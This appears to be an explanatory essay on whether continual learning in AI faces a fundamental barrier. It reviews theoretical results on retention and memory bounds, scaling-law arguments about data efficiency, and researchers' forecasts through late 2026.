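The view generated by a world model made the answers slightly worse. Its camera was typically 1.4 metres out of position and pointed 14 degrees off, which can be enough to make the wrong object appear nearest. When the model had two or three starting views, a generated view helped as much as the true one, raising the score from 68.0% to about 76%. Zhao and colleagues also built a system that consults other kinds of picture, such as depth maps and panoramas, when the generated view would change the answer. It scored 61.4% on the questions about moving.

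Even with the true view, the model got about a third of those questions wrong. On questions about which object was farthest away, the true view lowered its score from 68.4% to 58.2%, perhaps because it showed only what was ahead. A perfect world model that supplied one ordinary picture would therefore leave many of these errors uncorrected. The tested model would still have to judge distances in the picture and combine them with what it had seen before.

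## The case for a fundamental barrier and the replies

The case for a fundamental barrier relies on general arguments, because however many models fail, their failures can't prove that every possible design would fail. The most rigorous of these arguments are two sets of proofs about continual learning.

### A proof about perfect retention

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, start from a yes-or-no test of whether a model still does a task well enough, for example with an error below 5%. Let SAT_i be the set of all weights that pass the test for task i. After t tasks, an optimal learner must have weights θ_t that pass every test so far:

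$$\theta_t \in \text{SAT}_1 \cap \text{SAT}_2 \cap \dots \cap \text{SAT}_t$$

It must manage this after every task, for every sequence of tasks of the permitted kind.

In the two-weight network from the forgetting example, the exact solutions to task A form the line w₁ = 1, and those to task B form the line w₁ + w₂ = 0. The lines cross at (1, −1), so an optimal learner must end there after both tasks. Task C requires w₂ = 0, so no weights solve all three tasks and no learner can be optimal.

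The first theorem is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of solutions can be any polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions) or any tropical hypersurface. An algorithm that always finds a point where two sets overlap also determines whether they overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues cite earlier work to show that deciding this is NP-complete for these shapes.

Their main example, a linear model that has to keep its error on every data point within a fixed bound, is doubtful. Each data point places two linear inequalities on the weights, so a learner that stored the points from every task could find suitable weights by linear programming, for which fast methods exist. Neural networks are a better example, but their difficulty doesn't come from learning tasks in sequence. Theorists showed in the late 1980s that finding the right weights for a network of just three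 units, on a single task, is already NP-hard in the worst case. Ordinary training works anyway because the cases that matter in practice are rarely the worst ones.

The second theorem concerns memory. After task A, the weights (1, 0), (1, −1) and every other point on the line are good answers. The learner has no way to predict which of them the next task will require, so if it stores only the point it reached, it may go wrong when B arrives. Under some regularity conditions, an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every class of still-valid solutions, where two solutions are in the same class if no permitted task could distinguish them. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. It doesn't have to mean storing every experience. In the two-weight network, A's single example is enough to reconstruct the whole line.

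Both theorems cover any learning algorithm, including whatever procedure a brain follows, and people don't meet this definition of optimal. An accountant who moves into management will get worse at some parts of accounting and may have to look things up, but that doesn't mean the accountant can't learn. Legg's standard doesn't require perfect retention either. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude from their result that existing methods are rules of thumb for a hard problem, and that replay tends to work better than penalties on weight changes because it comes closer to perfect memory.

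### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, ask how much a learner has to store. The learner meets k tasks in turn. It can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but afterwards it has only what it kept in memory. At the end, its error must be at most ε on every task, with 99% probability. A single rule of a known type fits all the tasks, so they never contradict each other. Even so, there are types of rule for which any such learner needs on the order of

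$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits}$$

Here b is the number of bits that describe one input. The VC dimension d measures how complex the type of rule is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that such rules can label in every possible way.

Doubling the number of tasks therefore doubles the memory needed. In learning theory, one task requires roughly d/ε examples, so the bound is close to the memory needed to store a training set for every task.

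The proof treats the learner's memory as a message passed between three people. Alice holds the early tasks, each containing a few items labelled "yes". Bob holds a final task, a large set of similar items labelled "no", all related to just one of the early tasks. Charlie receives one item and has to label it. Alice doesn't know which early task will matter, so she has to pass on details of all of them, unless Bob passes on a great deal about his own set.

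The result changes if the learner can go through the tasks more than once. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs memory of about

$$\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/c} d\,b$$

apart from factors that grow more slowly. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000. The factor multiplying d·b is then 10,000 for two passes, 100 for four and 10 for eight. Many jobs allow something like this, since monthly accounts come round twelve times a year. Replay produces the same kind of repetition artificially.

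Even the single-pass bound rules out only a fixed-size memory. A rank-8 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 8.4 megabytes. Storing a new one every day for a 40-year career would take about 123 gigabytes, less than half of what a million-token conversation needed in the 80-layer example. The system would still have to choose and combine the right adapters, which is a design problem. Chen and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence that the problem is intractable, but they note that deep networks have "upended" earlier predictions of intractability from the same branch of theory.

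### A world too large for any model

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argue, in Sequoia Capital's summary of their "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. On this view, training a model once can't be enough, however large the dataset.

A model with one weight shows why. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², but the model can only compute y = wx. No fixed w is right for every x, but w = 3 gives the right answer at x = 3, and w = 8 does at x = 8. A learner that keeps adjusting w as x changes can always be right at the current x, even though the true relationship never changes and the model is too simple to represent it. By x = 8, the learner has forgotten the weight it used at x = 3, but this does no harm unless x returns to 3.

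This is a good argument for continual learning, but it doesn't show that there is a fundamental barrier. Something in the system has to keep changing, but under the hypothesis it doesn't have to be the weights. A frozen model with a growing store of notes also updates its approximations, although it may run out of room or fail to find the right note. Sutton also doesn't think that trained networks are incapable of the rest. He says the ideas behind continual backpropagation can cure forgetting. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. They object to how developers currently train networks, especially to synthetic data, which they call "a big mistake".

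### Shared representations

Baseten, the model-hosting company, makes a claim about large networks in particular: a general model can't absorb something new without disturbing internal representations that its other skills rely on. One layer is enough to examine this. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. A training step on one example changes the matrix by ΔW = −η δ xᵀ, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For any other input x′, the output then shifts by

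$$\Delta W\,x' = -\eta\,\delta\,(x\cdot x')$$

The shift is zero only if the two inputs are at right angles. A layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a general model's inputs probably use all of them. The claim is therefore true in its strict form, since any change to such a layer alters its output for at least some old inputs.

The size of the change matters. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a step that fully corrected the layer's output for a new example would shift its output for an unrelated example by about 1.6% as much. Real inputs aren't random, and related ones overlap more, which could help explain how "vermilion" spread to sand and skin after training on a single text. Small shifts also accumulate, and 2,000 independent shifts of 1.6% would together be about 70% as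 large as one full correction.

This gives a reason to worry about long sequences of updates, but developers can make design changes to keep the shifts from accumulating. Replay, divergence penalties and sparse memory layers all help keep the shifts small. Baseten's preferred alternative, many specialised models instead of one general model, would also limit the damage.

### Pictures as tokens

A similar claim about vision is that splitting an image into tokens gives the model the wrong kind of input. A fixed grid does make fine detail harder to read. However, Depth Anything V2, which judged depth far better than the multimodal models, also splits images into patches. Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vectors also usually encoded the correct depth order, even when its answers were wrong.

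Some failures would also remain however well images were encoded, because the models lacked a reliable way to transform a layout. Small models had trouble turning a string upside down even when it was plain text, and describing SpinBench's scenes in words helped only a little with views from the side.

### How much data people need

The amount of data models need is a stronger argument against relying on scale. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He argues against the reply that evolution did most of a person's training. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, so it has no room for anything like a frontier model's weights. Counting what people see would raise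 their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind have the same general intelligence with far less data.

Larger models learn more from each token, so one might expect size to close the gap. The usual scaling law for N weights and D tokens suggests that it can't:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Training cost is roughly proportional to N times D. For a given budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes the size term 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The number of tokens could then shrink by a factor of

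$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

A model that needed 10 trillion tokens would still need more than a trillion, almost 6,000 times a person's 200 million. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

If he is right, scaling the present method won't close this part of the gap. But the constants come from one family of models trained in one way, and a new method could have different ones. The law also describes how fast pretraining reduces the loss, whereas an employee starts a job already educated. A trained model can learn quickly in context, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

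Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related complaint in an interview with Patel (2025), *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". He was arguing for more research, so by "fundamental" he seems to have meant that the problem is deep, which doesn't rule out fixing it.

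### The case for building on what exists

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, regards continual learning mainly as a systems problem. On this view, a model whose weights never change would behave as if it had learned on the job if the software around it stored the right information and retrieved it at the right time. People sometimes call this the prosaic case because it relies on notes, search and longer contexts, not a new learning algorithm.

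Patel objected to it in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what had gone wrong. No student would learn to play this way, he argued, however good the notes became. He had seen something similar with Claude Code, which would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

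The comparison is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. It is weaker for office work, where employees can write down much of what they learn, such as who approves what. Notes also work better for models than they did in 2025, and in Epoch's board game they now help the best models improve with practice. A comment published with Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) suggests that developers could train models in so many varied environments that adapting to an unfamiliar job, and taking useful notes on it, became a general skill.

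The same commenter points out that a company can learn even if its individual agents learn slowly. Tens of thousands of copies could collect experience, notice which skill they all lacked and build training exercises for it. Such a system could need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. In the essay itself, Patel raises a more ordinary difficulty: most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, and a separate training process for every small part of a job isn't worth building.

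Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that training by trial and error needn't differ in kind from how people learn. In his view, people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust after very few examples. He thought current models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree and said both were shrinking. He added that something other than learning on the job limited AI on most useful tasks, since agents often failed at programming tasks that take a person three hours.

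Andrew Lampinen describes two paths to continual learning. One combines existing parts, such as in-context learning, retrieval and further training of the weights. The loop that Dong and colleagues built for text games is a small example. The other removes the boundary between context and weights, so that a system no longer stores what it has just read separately from what it knows. Behrouz and colleagues' Hope model, whose blocks change at different speeds, partly does this. The first path is easier to try on a frontier model, while the second might avoid having to decide what to transfer from context to weights and when. Neither path relies on anything that the proofs rule out.

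### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasts show whether informed people expect a barrier, though they can't establish whether one exists. Some are now old enough to check. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts two camps in 2025. Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Sutskever agreed. In August, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had "some evidence" for a more hopeful view. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October that AGI was still a decade away because "the problems are tractable, but they're still difficult".

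Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a bolder prediction. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), a February blog post, he expected a solution to continual learning during 2026, while sceptics thought a full solution was more likely around 2028. By early December 2026, the prediction had not come true for the kind of learning in Legg's example. The best models had begun to improve with practice, but only over short runs and with the help of notes. Someone who counts good notes as continual learning could reasonably give Douglas partial credit.

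Patel changed his mind more than once, and his reasons are more useful than his dates:

| Date | Patel's view of the learning gap | When he expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | There was no obvious way to add continual learning to current models | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns on the job as well as a person |
| December 2025 | Developers would make a start, then improve on it gradually | A first version in 2026, human level after another 5 to 10 years |
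| 2026, before November | Developers planned to have automated researchers solve it, and he left open whether they could | No date |
| November 2026 | The gap remained, but automated research would close it | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |

Patel didn't come to think that anyone had solved continual learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still describes basic learning abilities as something models lack. On 24 November he said of GPT-6 that "it can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". His example in the 2032 bet was also a video editor, one who comes to know the channel over six months.

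Patel's view of who would solve the problem changed. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, disagreed in the comments, arguing that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research, which might compress 5 to 15 years of work into 1 to 3. The same person had put even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel had.

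By 13 November 2026 Patel had largely accepted this argument. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives two main reasons. First, AI had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, without being able to ask deep questions of its own. Second, AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models are good at, because a developer can measure whether a new training method works without understanding why. The evaluation group METR had also found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI.

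Patel thinks learning itself can be a target for such research, since researchers can measure how fast a model masters a game it has never seen. This partly answers his old objection, because an agent that remembers nothing from last week can still run thousands of experiments and keep whichever training method scores best. But how fast a model learns a game may be a poor guide to how well it learns a job. To find out whether a method still works after a year of varied work, researchers have to test it on a year's worth of such work or find a shorter test that predicts the result.

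Others doubt that automating AI research would lead to expert ability in everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's finding is evidence only about automating AI research. AI could still be held back in fields where data are hard to collect, however good its research becomes. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need less of that data, but it would still need somewhere to practise. Lambert (2026), writing in October in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expected models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that research depends on. He thought this would make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature".

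Two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, debated the timing in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, puts the chance of AI outperforming every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil, a researcher, puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation, which would have to include jobs that people learn by doing, is 2040. He also expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game shop, in 2027. Doing so without training on those games beforehand would test learning from experience far more broadly than a single board game does.
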